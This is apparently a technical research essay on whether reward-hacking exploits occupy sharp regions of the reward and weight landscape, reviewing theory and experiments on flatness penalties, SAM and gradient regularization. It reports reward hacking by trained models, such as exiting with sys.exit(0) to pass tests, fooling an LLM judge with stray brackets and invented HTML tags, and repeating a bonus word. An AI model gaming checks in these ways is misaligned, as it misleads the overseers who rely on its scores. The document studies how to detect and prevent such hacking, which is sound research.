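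Like the KL divergence, these distances measure how far probabilities move, regardless of which behaviors resemble each other. Suppose sys.exit(1) and an honest program start out equally likely. Moving a probability of 0.001 from either one to the exploit, sys.exit(0), gives the same KL divergence from the starting policy, even though sys.exit(1) differs from the exploit by a single character. A KL penalty can therefore hold back an exploit because it is rare under the starting policy, but not because its reward is much higher than that of similar behaviors. The rewards of similar behaviors matter only if developers build them into the objective, as in the smoothed reward described earlier.

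### Searching over designs

When gradient search moves the behavior itself, the rewards of neighboring behaviors automatically affect the search. For example, an engineer can describe a rocket as a list of numbers and adjust them in whatever direction raises its score. Each step then depends on how the score changes between nearby designs.

Scott Garrabrant asked how this kind of search interacts with Goodhart's law. He suspected that human approval is a good guide to value among sampled designs, even when the sample is very large, but a bad guide among designs that local search has tuned to win approval. Adversarial examples made him especially worried.

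He also proposed a test that uses a true function V and a proxy U for it. The experimenter samples one set of designs at random and improves another set by gradient steps on U, then compares the true values of designs from the two sets whose proxy scores are nearly equal. Matching the scores controls for the fact that gradient search reaches higher proxy scores than sampling does.

One respondent to Garrabrant predicted that local search would be a safer way to optimize for human approval than random sampling. Local search is like water flowing downhill. In the United States, that water is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is below sea level, because a huge network of slopes leads to the river. Random sampling would hit equal areas of the two places equally often. The respondent thought that working rockets probably have similarly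 broad basins of almost-working rockets around them, while a rocket that spells out a message to its judge is fragile. If so, local search could be safer even if convincing messages were more common than almost-working rockets.

That argument depends on how much of the search space slopes up towards each optimum, which is different from how wide the optimum is at the top. Another answer described a proxy whose errors form narrow spikes with broad bases. Random sampling rarely hits the tip of such a spike, but gradient search will climb to it from anywhere on the base, so a rare, steep optimum can still be easy to find.

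Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran Garrabrant's test. Their designs were lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1. The true function was a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could easily copy them. The proxy was a network of the same shape, trained to match the true function's values at 50 random points. They sampled a million designs, improved a copy of each with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and grouped both the originals and the improved copies into narrow bands of proxy score. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

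At equal proxy scores, the designs from gradient search had lower true values than the random ones, as Garrabrant feared. Then they changed only how they trained the proxy, matching it to the true function's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values, and gradient search did better than sampling. They also drew 100 random designs at a time and kept the one with the best proxy score. At equal proxy scores, these designs had the same true values as those from plain sampling, so picking the best of many random designs did not create the gap.

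A proxy can have accurate values but very inaccurate slopes. For example, if the true reward is V(x) and the proxy is U(x) = V(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x), the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10, so gradient search follows the ripples. A proxy that is too high by 5 everywhere has the correct slopes, so gradient search goes exactly where it would with V.

Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, later proved a related bound. Suppose the search takes m steps with step size λ, the true function's slope never exceeds ℓ, and κ limits how fast that slope changes. Compared with following the true slopes from the same starting point, following the proxy changes the final true value by at most

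mλℓ(1 + λκ)^(m−1) × the largest error in the proxy's slope

For 50 steps with λ = 0.02 and both ℓ and κ equal to 1, this is about 2.6 times the largest slope error. The theorem assumes a smooth true function, so it doesn't apply to a test suite that only passes or fails. Designers usually can't observe the true slopes, so Hoang and colleagues estimate them from pairs of designs with known scores. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) extends the approach to small datasets by first training on synthetic functions.

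Reinforcement learning on language models provides a test closer to ordinary training, because it adjusts the policy's weights instead of following the slope of the reward between texts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods reached broadly similar true scores, though reinforcement learning did worse at first and its true score later peaked higher.

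Training the proxy on more data raises the peak true reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the largest gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The largest dataset has 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but this square root is only about 40% larger. The pattern held for best-of-n sampling and a method that raises each answer's probability exponentially with its proxy score.

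## When the two kinds of sharpness coincide

Reinforcement learning adjusts weights, so the drop in reward around an exploit affects training only if it also appears in the weight landscape. Whether it does depends on how changes in the weights affect the policy's behavior. In two invented examples, a narrow reward can produce any amount of curvature in the weights when the action is continuous, but may produce almost none when the choice is among separate behaviors.

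### Illustration: one continuous action

Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and always takes the action a = cθ, where the action is a number, such as the force a motor applies. The constant c is the policy's sensitivity, meaning how far the action moves when the weight moves by 1. The reward is a bell curve of width w around zero:

r(a) = exp(−a²/2w²)

The expected return is then J(θ) = exp(−c²θ²/2w²). Its optimum is at θ = 0, where its curvature is −c²/w².

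| Width w | Sensitivity c | Curvature at the optimum | Return after θ moves by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 100 | −10,000 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −10,000 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.99995 |

With a width w of 0.01, an action that is off by 0.03 earns only about 0.01, so the reward is narrow. But the return depends on the sensitivity c and the width w only through their ratio. If c is also 0.01, the weight landscape, including its curvature, is identical to that of a reward 100 times as wide with a sensitivity of 1, and measuring the return at different weights can't distinguish the two. At a learning rate of 0.001, gradient ascent is stable only for curvatures up to 2,000 in size. It can therefore settle on the narrow reward when c = 0.01, but not on the broad one when c = 100.

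If two optima have the same sensitivity, the one with higher curvature is narrower, and a peak of width 0.01 has 10,000 times the curvature of one of width 1. Sensitivity isn't guaranteed to be equal in real networks, because rescaling a network's layers changes how much individual weights matter without changing the network's behavior.

The environment can also make the return sharp. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, plot the return of neural networks that control a pendulum. The landscape is smooth for a single pendulum but fractal for a double one, whose chaotic motion turns tiny differences in the weights into large differences in behavior. Even if the reward has bounded slopes, theory guarantees only that a weight change of size d alters the return by at most a constant times d^α, where α = −ln γ/λ. The discount factor γ sets how much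 a reward counts if it comes one step later, and λ measures how fast nearby motions separate. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, so making the weight change 1,000 times smaller only halves this bound.

### Noise in the actions and noise in the weights

Policies for continuous control usually add random noise to their actions. Wang, Herbert and Gao show that this noise smooths the return, because each point in the landscape becomes an average over nearby actions. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of s lowers the highest possible return from 1 to

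w / √(w² + s²)

Suppose an honest behavior has a peak of height 0.5 and width 1, while an exploit has a peak of height 1 and width 0.01. The exploit gives the higher return only if the noise s is below about 0.017, because with more noise a policy aimed at the exploit misses it too often.

So training can avoid narrow peaks because of exploration noise, a different mechanism from a preference for flat minima. The noise also removes narrow peaks that designers want. Wang, Herbert and Gao use this effect to explain why policy gradients work poorly on quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft whose best policy sits on a narrow peak that the noise averages away. Too little noise also caused failures, because the landscape stayed rough. The protection against narrow peaks may be temporary. If the algorithm adjusts the noise level as well as the average action, any strict local maximum it converges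 to must have no noise. By then, however, the policy may have settled on a broad peak too far from the narrow one to find it.

Evolution strategies add noise to the weights instead. They score many slightly altered copies of a network and move the weights towards the copies that did well. In the example, weight noise of size t has the same effect as action noise of size ct, so it lowers the peak return to 1/√(1 + c²t²/w²).

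| Width w | Sensitivity c | Peak return with action noise of 0.1 | Peak return with weight noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Action noise nearly eliminates both narrow rewards but has little effect on the broad ones. Weight noise leaves the narrow reward almost intact when c = 0.01 but nearly eliminates the broad one when c = 100.

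In the discussion of *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, a forum post about fine-tuning language models this way, one commenter agrees that weight noise favors wider basins but doubts that it reduces reward hacking in general. The commenter sees no reason for hacks to share a simple property such as sensitivity to weight changes, because they aren't a natural category in either the model or the reward function. The discussion also includes a suggestion, later partly retracted, that noisy sampling may miss a very narrow basin. The reason for the retraction is that if one of 1,000 altered copies hits the exploit and earns 100 while the others earn 1, that copy has the largest influence on the update, which makes the next round of samples more likely to hit the exploit again.

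### Illustration: one rewarded behavior among many

A coding agent chooses among separate texts instead of points on a line. Suppose it has N possible behaviors, of which only an exploit earns 1 and all the others earn 0. A softmax turns a score for each behavior, called a logit, into a probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. If the exploit's logit is θ and the others stay at 0, the expected return equals the exploit's probability p:

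J = p = σ(θ − ln(N − 1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope is p(1 − p) and the curvature is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The curvature has a maximum magnitude of about 0.096, at p = 0.21 and p = 0.79, for every N. Going from two behaviors to a million makes the exploit far rarer, but it only shifts the curve by about 13.8 along the θ axis without making it sharper. A policy that starts at θ = 0 then begins far from the exploit, where the curve is nearly flat and learning is slow.

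At the other end, the fully learned exploit sits on a plateau, as in the earlier one-weight example, which is the case N = 2. The implicit penalty of gradient descent, applied to this example, is

(η/4)(J′)² = (η/4) p²(1 − p)²

The penalty is largest at p = ½ and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so it does not push the agent away from an exploit it has already learned. It also has little effect while the agent is learning the exploit. Compared with gradient flow on J alone, the penalty multiplies the slope by 1 − (η/2)J″. At a learning rate of 0.1, this slows learning by at most 0.5% while p is below ½ and speeds it up by at most 0.5% once p is above ½.

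A more general result covers rewards of any shape. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, consider a single choice among any number of actions, each with its own logit and a reward between 0 and 1. They prove that the curvature of the expected return never exceeds 5/2 in size in any direction. The slope with respect to an action's logit is

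π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

where π(a) is the action's probability. Since the rewards of neighboring behaviors play no special role here, a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 between almost identical programs is subject to the same limit as a smooth one.

In a language model, many weights jointly determine each logit, so sharpness in the weights also depends on the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. This sharpness can far exceed the limit for logits, but, as in the earlier example of a rescaled weight, the excess comes from how the network represents the policy.

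The plateau also exists in language models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider rewards between −1 and 1 and outputs of up to L tokens. For each prompt, they prove that the gradient of the expected reward has a length of at most

6 · L · ‖M‖ · V^(1/3)

where ‖M‖ bounds the size of the logits' Jacobian and V is the variance of the reward across the model's own outputs. With a pass-or-fail reward, V = p(1 − p). If the model passes all but one time in a million, the bound is about 63 times lower than if it passes half the time. When V is low, higher derivatives also vanish, so the region is flat and not just momentarily level. The result applies equally to a model that always solves the problem and one that always quits early.

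### A bound for any reward

One inequality explains why the two examples behave so differently. The total variation distance between two policies is the probability that must move between behaviors to turn one into the other. If the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1, the expected return can change by at most this distance. For the coding agent with three behaviors, the distance over the whole of training was 0.89, and the expected return changed by 0.64.

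*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses this distance to guarantee that updates improve a policy, and then replaces it with the KL divergence, which is easier to work with. Pinsker's inequality allows the replacement, because it limits the distance to √(KL/2). For a small weight change ε, the KL divergence is about ½εᵀFε. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) combines the same two steps in one of its proofs. Together they give, to leading order,

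|J(θ + ε) − J(θ)| ≤ (highest reward − lowest reward) · ½√(εᵀFε)

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the probabilities of behaviors change as the weights move in each direction:

F = Σ p_θ(b) ∇log p_θ(b) ∇log p_θ(b)ᵀ

This bound depends on the reward only through its range, so a policy that barely changes when its weights change has a flat return, whatever the reward's shape. In the softmax example, F is p(1 − p). At p = ½, the bound equals the true change to first order, ε/4. At p = 0.99, the bound is 0.050ε, while the true change is 0.0099ε.

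In the example with a continuous action, the bound does not constrain the deterministic policy. Any change in its action moves all the probability at once, so the curvature there has no limit. Adding noise of size s makes F equal to c²/s², and the slope of the return then cannot exceed c/(2s), however narrow the reward.

Long tasks need more care because small changes at each step add up. If a coding agent writes 1,000 tokens and a weight change produces a KL divergence of 0.00001 at each token, the total is 0.01, and the return can change by up to about 7% of the reward range. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) gives a version of the bound that averages the distance over states. Its error term contains the factor 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

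Measuring flatness among policies instead of weights removes the arbitrary effect of how sensitive the policy is to changes in the weights. *SHAPO* (2026) contrasts neighborhoods of weights defined by ordinary distance with neighborhoods of policies defined by KL divergence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains for high reward across a KL neighborhood and distinguishes this from flatness in the weights.

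Even this notion doesn't detect a narrow exploit. In the softmax example, suppose an adversary may choose any policy whose KL divergence from the current one is at most 0.01. If the exploit's probability is 0.50, the adversary can lower it to 0.43, but if it is 0.99, only to 0.969. The exploit is therefore more robust when it is nearly certain, and the number of similar programs that fail doesn't affect the result.

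### When the inference is sound

We can infer that an exploit with a narrow reward peak also has sharp weights only if small weight changes lead to nearby behaviors, as when they slightly change a motor's force. In the softmax example, a weight change only moves probability between behaviors, which can be near each other or far apart. The policy must also be sensitive enough that a small weight change can produce the errors that ruin the exploit. Finally, the policy's noise must be small compared with the width of the peak, because otherwise the peak hardly appears in the expected return.

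Whether training will choose the honest behavior also depends on how sensitive the policy is at each optimum. In the example with a continuous action, a preference for flatness favors the optimum with the lower ratio of sensitivity to width, c/w. An honest optimum 100 times as broad as the exploit's has no advantage in flatness if the policy is also 100 times as sensitive there. The preference for flatness must also outweigh any extra reward from the exploit.

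Robot control comes closest to meeting these conditions, because its actions are numbers with a natural distance. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a theorem for this setting. They call a maximum E-flat if the expected return stays exactly the same for every weight change of length up to E and falls for some longer one. They call a policy Δ-action robust if the return stays the same when an error of length up to Δ changes each action, and falls for some larger error. The theorem links the two radii:

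Δ ≤ ‖M‖E + a term of order E²

The theorem assumes a Gaussian policy, in which the network outputs an average action and adds normally distributed noise whose spread doesn't depend on the weights. A weight change ε then shifts the average action by about Mε, where M is the Jacobian of the average action with respect to the weights. Shifting the average of a Gaussian has the same effect as adding a fixed error to every action, so the altered policy gets the return that the original would get with action errors of Mε. If the return is flat in the weights, those errors don't reduce it.

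This argument covers only errors that a small weight change can produce. The inequality gives an upper bound on the robust radius, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose a weight change of length 1 can move one joint of a robot by 10 and another by only 0.01. If the return is flat for weight changes up to length E = 0.1, the inequality allows a robust radius of 1, but flatness guarantees robustness only up to 0.001 for the second joint. An error of 0.002 in that joint could still cause a large drop in return. The definition of action robustness also allows a separate error at every step, while a single weight change shifts the actions in all situations together.

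Ackermann and colleagues partly repair this by assuming that the Jacobian has full row rank, meaning that for any direction, some weight change moves the action that way. This rules out a sensitivity of zero, but not a very low one. A guarantee needs to replace ‖M‖ with the sensitivity in the least sensitive direction. In the one-weight example, the return stays above 0.995 within a distance of 0.1 in θ for both the broad optimum (w = c = 1) and the narrow one (w = c = 0.01). The action error that keeps the return above that level is 0.1 for the broad optimum and 0.001 for the narrow one.

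Lee and Yoon acknowledge that they can't guarantee a bounded Jacobian in deep networks, and list common practices that help keep it small, such as penalizing large weights and clipping gradients. But the smaller the Jacobian, the less we can infer about the reward from flatness, because a policy whose actions barely change with its parameters has a flat return whatever the reward is.

### From robustness to accurate rewards

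Ackermann and colleagues extend the theorem from robust actions to accurate proxy rewards. They assume that the slope of the proxy changes by at most β times the distance between two actions. A flat maximum then limits the slope of the proxy at the average action to

G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β · (average length of the noise)

where L̂ is the fall in return that their definition of flatness tolerates and D is the robust radius. With enough flatness, and not too much noise, the policy seldom samples a sharp pair, meaning two nearby actions with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually, each such pair is evidence of an error in the proxy.

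The bound is weakest for narrow exploits. For the bell-shaped reward with width w, β is 1/w². With a width of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the last term alone is about 800, while the reward's steepest slope is 61, so the theorem excludes nothing. With a width of 1 and the same noise, that term is 0.08 and the bound can be informative.

Sharp pairs are also a poor test for an exploit that the policy has fully learned. Ackermann and colleagues count pairs among actions that the policy samples. If a coding agent always writes sys.exit(0), it never samples the failing sys.exit(1), so it produces no sharp pairs. Their theorem gives the minimum error that sharp pairs cause, so a proxy can still be inaccurate when there are none. They say they have not shown whether their method prevents training from converging to flat but incorrect regions.

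A perfectly accurate reward model can also produce an arbitrarily flat landscape, as Razin and colleagues prove, because accuracy depends on how the model ranks outputs and flatness depends on how far apart it scores them. Their result concerns the start of training, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about maxima, but it means a flat region alone is not evidence of an accurate reward.

### Experiments on robust control

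Lee and Yoon tested their claim on three simulated robots. They trained each robot either with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of updates, or with PPO plus sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). They ran five trials per condition and averaged each evaluation over 100 test runs. They also compared SAM with RARL, which trains the robot against an adversary that disturbs it. The table shows the return without noise, the return after adding action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the share of the noise-free return that remained.

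| Robot | PPO | PPO with SAM | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 (31%) | 6,523 → 4,949 (76%) | 4,996 → 3,412 (68%) |
| Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 (46%) | 3,766 → 2,312 (61%) | 2,819 → 1,645 (58%) |
| Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 (12%) | 5,129 → 2,033 (40%) | 4,020 → 764 (19%) |

SAM also made the weight landscape flatter, as the theorem requires. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 15,193 to 276 for HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 for Walker2d and from 131 to 81 for Hopper. The robots with larger reductions also had larger gains in the share of return they kept. Three robots are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the claim that flatness contributes to robustness.

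SAM also helped with some disturbances that the theorem doesn't cover. Making the Hopper's torso 20% heavier cut PPO's return from 3,215 to 1,556, while PPO with SAM stayed at about 3,500. In two simple environments with discrete actions, noise in the logits also did less harm after training with SAM. For example, the score on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, fell from 500 to 481 with SAM and to 464 without it.

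Another test used TRPO, the method from *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, instead of PPO. The version with SAM again lost less return under action noise. The mass and friction results add no independent evidence, because the scores listed for plain TRPO are identical to those for plain PPO on all three robots. The SAM radius also needs tuning. On Hopper, 0.01 worked best, 0.005 brought little benefit, and 0.05 made training unstable.

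The experiment closest to the optimistic argument is a navigation task with a very narrow passage between two obstacles. PPO tended to take the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while the agent trained with SAM kept a safer distance. Here a preference for flat minima moved training away from a narrow strategy. Staying close to the obstacles was narrow because small steering errors caused collisions, and small weight changes could produce such errors.

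### A robust policy can still be an exploit

All of these experiments measured success by the same reward they used for training, and none included an exploit that earned reward without doing the task. They show that a flatter policy keeps earning the same reward when something disturbs its actions, but an exploit can do that too.

For example, suppose a legged robot earns reward whenever a sensor in its foot touches the ground, as a proxy for standing upright. Lying down with the foot against the floor earns the full reward, and noise in the motors hardly matters. The same noise would knock over a standing robot. Flatness would then favor lying down, and the resulting policy would be robust in the theorem's sense. For training to favor standing, it would need a signal that distinguishes standing from lying down, which the flatness of the proxy's return doesn't provide.

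Robustness describes how the final policy responds to small changes, whereas avoiding an exploit depends on which of several distant policies training reaches. The theorem can rule out a final policy that fails under the errors small weight changes would cause, but it cannot distinguish a robust policy that does what the designers wanted from one that does not.

Lee and Yoon tested errors in the reward itself by adding zero-mean random noise to it during training. HalfCheetah's return fell from 4,820 to 3,688 with PPO, and from 6,530 to 5,990 with SAM. Random noise averages out over many attempts, but a faulty grader gives the same exploit the same undeserved reward every time, so more attempts reinforce the exploit.

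*Flat-RLVR* reports a different benefit of SAM in language models. Ordinary training tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. The paper calls this distribution sharpening, a sense of "sharp" unrelated to curvature or to the reward of similar answers. Adding SAM raised the share of math problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, while maintaining its accuracy on a single attempt. Under the assumptions of the paper's analysis, when two outputs both earn the full reward, the more probable one gains less of a lead over the other than it would without SAM.

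If the verifier accepts an exploit, the exploit belongs to this set of outputs counted as correct. A one-line exit may be more probable than any single honest program, in which case the effect would help preserve the honest programs. An elaborate exploit may start out rarer than the honest solutions, and the effect would then help preserve the exploit.

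## Experiments on whether exploits sit at sharp points

Lee and Yoon's robots had no exploit to find. Other researchers have trained networks on exploitable rewards and measured how sharp the result was, or added something to the training to make it flatter. If an added penalty reduces hacking, that may be evidence that exploits are sharp, but it is not evidence that training without the penalty would have avoided them.

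### From sharp pairs to errors in the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues have the most developed argument that flatness should reduce hacking. Under the assumptions described earlier, a policy at a flat maximum seldom samples sharp pairs, meaning two nearby answers with very different proxy rewards. The rest of their argument connects these pairs to the accuracy of the proxy. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

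σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and R is the true reward. The proxy makes its own prediction from its own scores, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made.

Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Two answers within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If their proxy scores differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy is too confident about which one people prefer. When a share P of the sampled pairs are like this, the proxy's loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

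2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

If K = 2, Lδ = 0.2 and one pair in ten is sharp, the excess is at least 0.02. For comparison, a proxy that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.

Flatness can therefore remove one source of error if the policy is Gaussian, the proxy is smooth and the true reward has a limited slope. Language models don't meet the first condition because they output discrete tokens, and arithmetic, as noted earlier, violates the third. Ackermann and colleagues concede both points, so the argument that flatness helps language models depends on their experiments.

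### Slopes during training

One experiment trained Pythia 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the true reward, so the researchers could check the proxy reward's accuracy throughout training. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference policy. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced the reference with the current policy, which they call a reference reset.

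After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and so did weight sharpness, measured as the largest drop in return among 32 random changes to the weights. The proxy's loss on answers from the current policy also fell.

This pattern fits the theory, but all three quantities also share a time trend, as they are high while the policy is changing and fall as it settles. In a separate run, a 0.5-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems and a second language model judged the answers. The gradient grew as the model began to fool the judge, and true accuracy collapsed.

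The earlier softmax example suggests another reason for this growth. The slope there is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the exploit, so it is about 25 times as large when p is 50% as when p is 1% or 99%. An honest behavior that earned the same reward would produce the same slopes, so a growing gradient may only indicate that the model is switching to a behavior that earns more reward. Someone monitoring the gradient could notice the switch, but could not tell from a small gradient whether the behavior the model settled on is honest.

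Deliberately changing the flatness gives better evidence of a causal link. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a summarizer with a penalty on the size of the gradient, stronger penalties led to a lower proxy loss. With a strong penalty, the loss even fell below its starting value, which didn't happen with a KL penalty or with resets. This is notable because the proxy had learned from the starting model's answers, so one would expect it to be most accurate at the start of training.

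### Curvature around agents that hack

The post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* directly examines the landscape around reward-hacking agents. Its author expected exploits to be sharp in policy space, where each coordinate is the probability of an action in some situation, and checked whether they were also sharp in parameter space.

The agents were copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a sentiment classifier supplied their reward. In the exploitable version, each occurrence of a bonus word in the text also added 1 to the reward, with no upper limit. Agents trained on this version repeated the word over and over. The author took ten conventionally trained agents, some from each version of the reward, moved their weights along the direction of greatest curvature, and plotted the training objective.

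Near the optimum, the objective's curvature was similar for hacking and non-hacking agents, but larger changes to the weights lowered the objective more for the hacking agents. The difference was greatest when only the last layer changed. The objective then fell steeply on one side of the optimum for the hacking agents and barely changed for the others.

The author presents this as a new finding that needs replication. It supports the optimistic argument less than it might seem to, because the stability limit on gradient descent depends on the curvature at the optimum itself, where the two groups looked alike. A difference that appears only farther from the optimum could matter to a method that tries large weight changes, but it does not affect that limit.

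The size of the rewards may also explain part of the difference. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every slope and curvature of the expected return by ten, even if the set of highly rewarded behaviors stays the same. The hacking agents could earn far more than the others, so a weight change that stopped the hacking could reduce their return by more. We can't check this from the plots, because they show the training objective rather than the return, and the author warns that the objective's values aren't comparable between runs. A fairer test would give an honest behavior and an exploit the same reward.

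### Cliffs around ordinary policies

Even if every hacking policy were sharp, sharpness would be useful evidence of hacking only if honest policies were usually flat. Measurements suggest that ordinary policies are often not flat.

Sullivan and colleagues found occasional cliffs in their plots of almost all of the 27 standard environments. Some of the most extreme were in easy tasks such as balancing a pole. To check that the cliffs weren't artifacts of the plotting, they trained 12 saved policies near cliffs and 12 others a little further. With A2C, an older policy-gradient method, the policies near cliffs lost between 0.3% and 8.5% of their reward on average, depending on the settings, while the others usually improved. With PPO, the average reward of the policies near cliffs never changed by more than 0.2%.

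So a common algorithm can work next to a cliff without falling off or having to move to a flatter region. Sullivan and colleagues also point out that any peak can look like a cliff or a plateau, depending on the scale of the plot.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control. They found that popular algorithms pass through regions where a single update to the weights can lead to a wide range of returns. They also found simple paths through parameter space from these regions to more stable policies. Ordinary training had evidently not followed those paths.

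Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used evolution strategies, a method that scores randomly altered copies of a network. At the start, many of the copies scored higher than the original. Partway through training, nearly all of them scored lower, yet the original kept improving. On Sudoku, the copies eventually scored several standard deviations below the original.

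No exploit was involved. The model had become good at the puzzles, and almost any random change of that size to its weights made it worse. The simplified model in the paper explains why this is unremarkable in a space with so many dimensions. If the return curves downward equally in r directions and nothing else affects it, the original beats the average copy by

√(r/2)

standard deviations. With 200 such directions, that is 10 standard deviations, however gentle the curvature in each.

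Whether the network is robust also depends on the size of the change. The copies were a distance of about 84 from the original in parameter space, while each actual update moved the weights by about 8. Most of that movement was in irrelevant directions, by roughly 15,000 to 1, and the model tolerated it. With much smaller random changes, some copies still beat the original.

To see how much the base rate matters, suppose 5% of trained policies hack their reward and a sharpness test flags 90% of those. If the test also flags 60% of honest policies, a flagged policy has only a 7% chance of being one that hacks its reward. If it flags just 5% of honest policies, the chance is 49%. These rates are invented, but the results above suggest that any test that only looks for cliffs or for harm from random weight changes is closer to the first case.

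### Training with a gradient penalty

Gradient regularization penalizes steep slopes in the weight landscape. In the code that Ackermann and colleagues give, training in effect maximizes

J(θ) − (γ/2) ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Following this objective exactly would require second derivatives. Instead, they compute the gradient once, move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the return fastest, and compute the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step setting ε, estimates the correction. In the maths experiments γ and ε are both 0.001, so the update reduces to the gradient at the shifted weights, much as in sharpness-aware minimization.

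Both gradients use the same sampled answers and the same rewards. The method doesn't score variations of an answer, so it can detect a narrow peak in reward only through the peak's effect on the weights. In a small ablation with one run per setting, drawing new answers at the shifted weights nearly doubled the running time, and the best result was worse.

The experiments tested the penalty on two kinds of task. AlpacaFarm is a set of everyday instructions, and the score is how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, scored by true accuracy. On GSM8K, the training reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a language model acting as judge. The trained models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, and all figures are percentages.

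| Task and model size | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
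| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The clearest hacking occurred in the runs with a judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model went from solving more than a third of the problems to solving almost none. Gradient regularization prevented this collapse and did better than the KL penalty.

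These comparisons have weaknesses. On GSM8K, the researchers took both penalty strengths from their other experiments without tuning them, so a better KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. The 0.5B results on GSM8K are averages of three runs, but the other rows in the table are not. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5B model, and gradient regularization won twice. Reference resets won the third time, when the reward model was most accurate, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

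They also count two other effects as reward hacking. On GSM8K with the rule-based reward, models trained without regularization concentrated on the points for correct formatting. On a harder set of maths problems, they kept improving on the easiest fifth but got slightly worse on the hardest fifth, from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The penalty helped, but the designers wanted correct answers to easy problems, so those answers aren't exploits in the sense used here.

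### What the penalty responds to

A variation on the softmax example shows how such a penalty can block an exploit. Suppose an agent has two possible behaviors, only the exploit earns reward, and its log-odds are k times a single weight. The number k is the policy's sensitivity to that weight. Compared with training on the return alone, the penalty multiplies the slope by

1 − γk² p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

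With γ = 0.001 and an initial exploit probability of 1%, the outcome depends on k:

| Sensitivity k | Effect of the penalty | Where the exploit's probability ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Slows learning by at most 24% | Approaches 100% |
| 200 | Cancels the slope at p = 2.7% | Stays at 2.7% |

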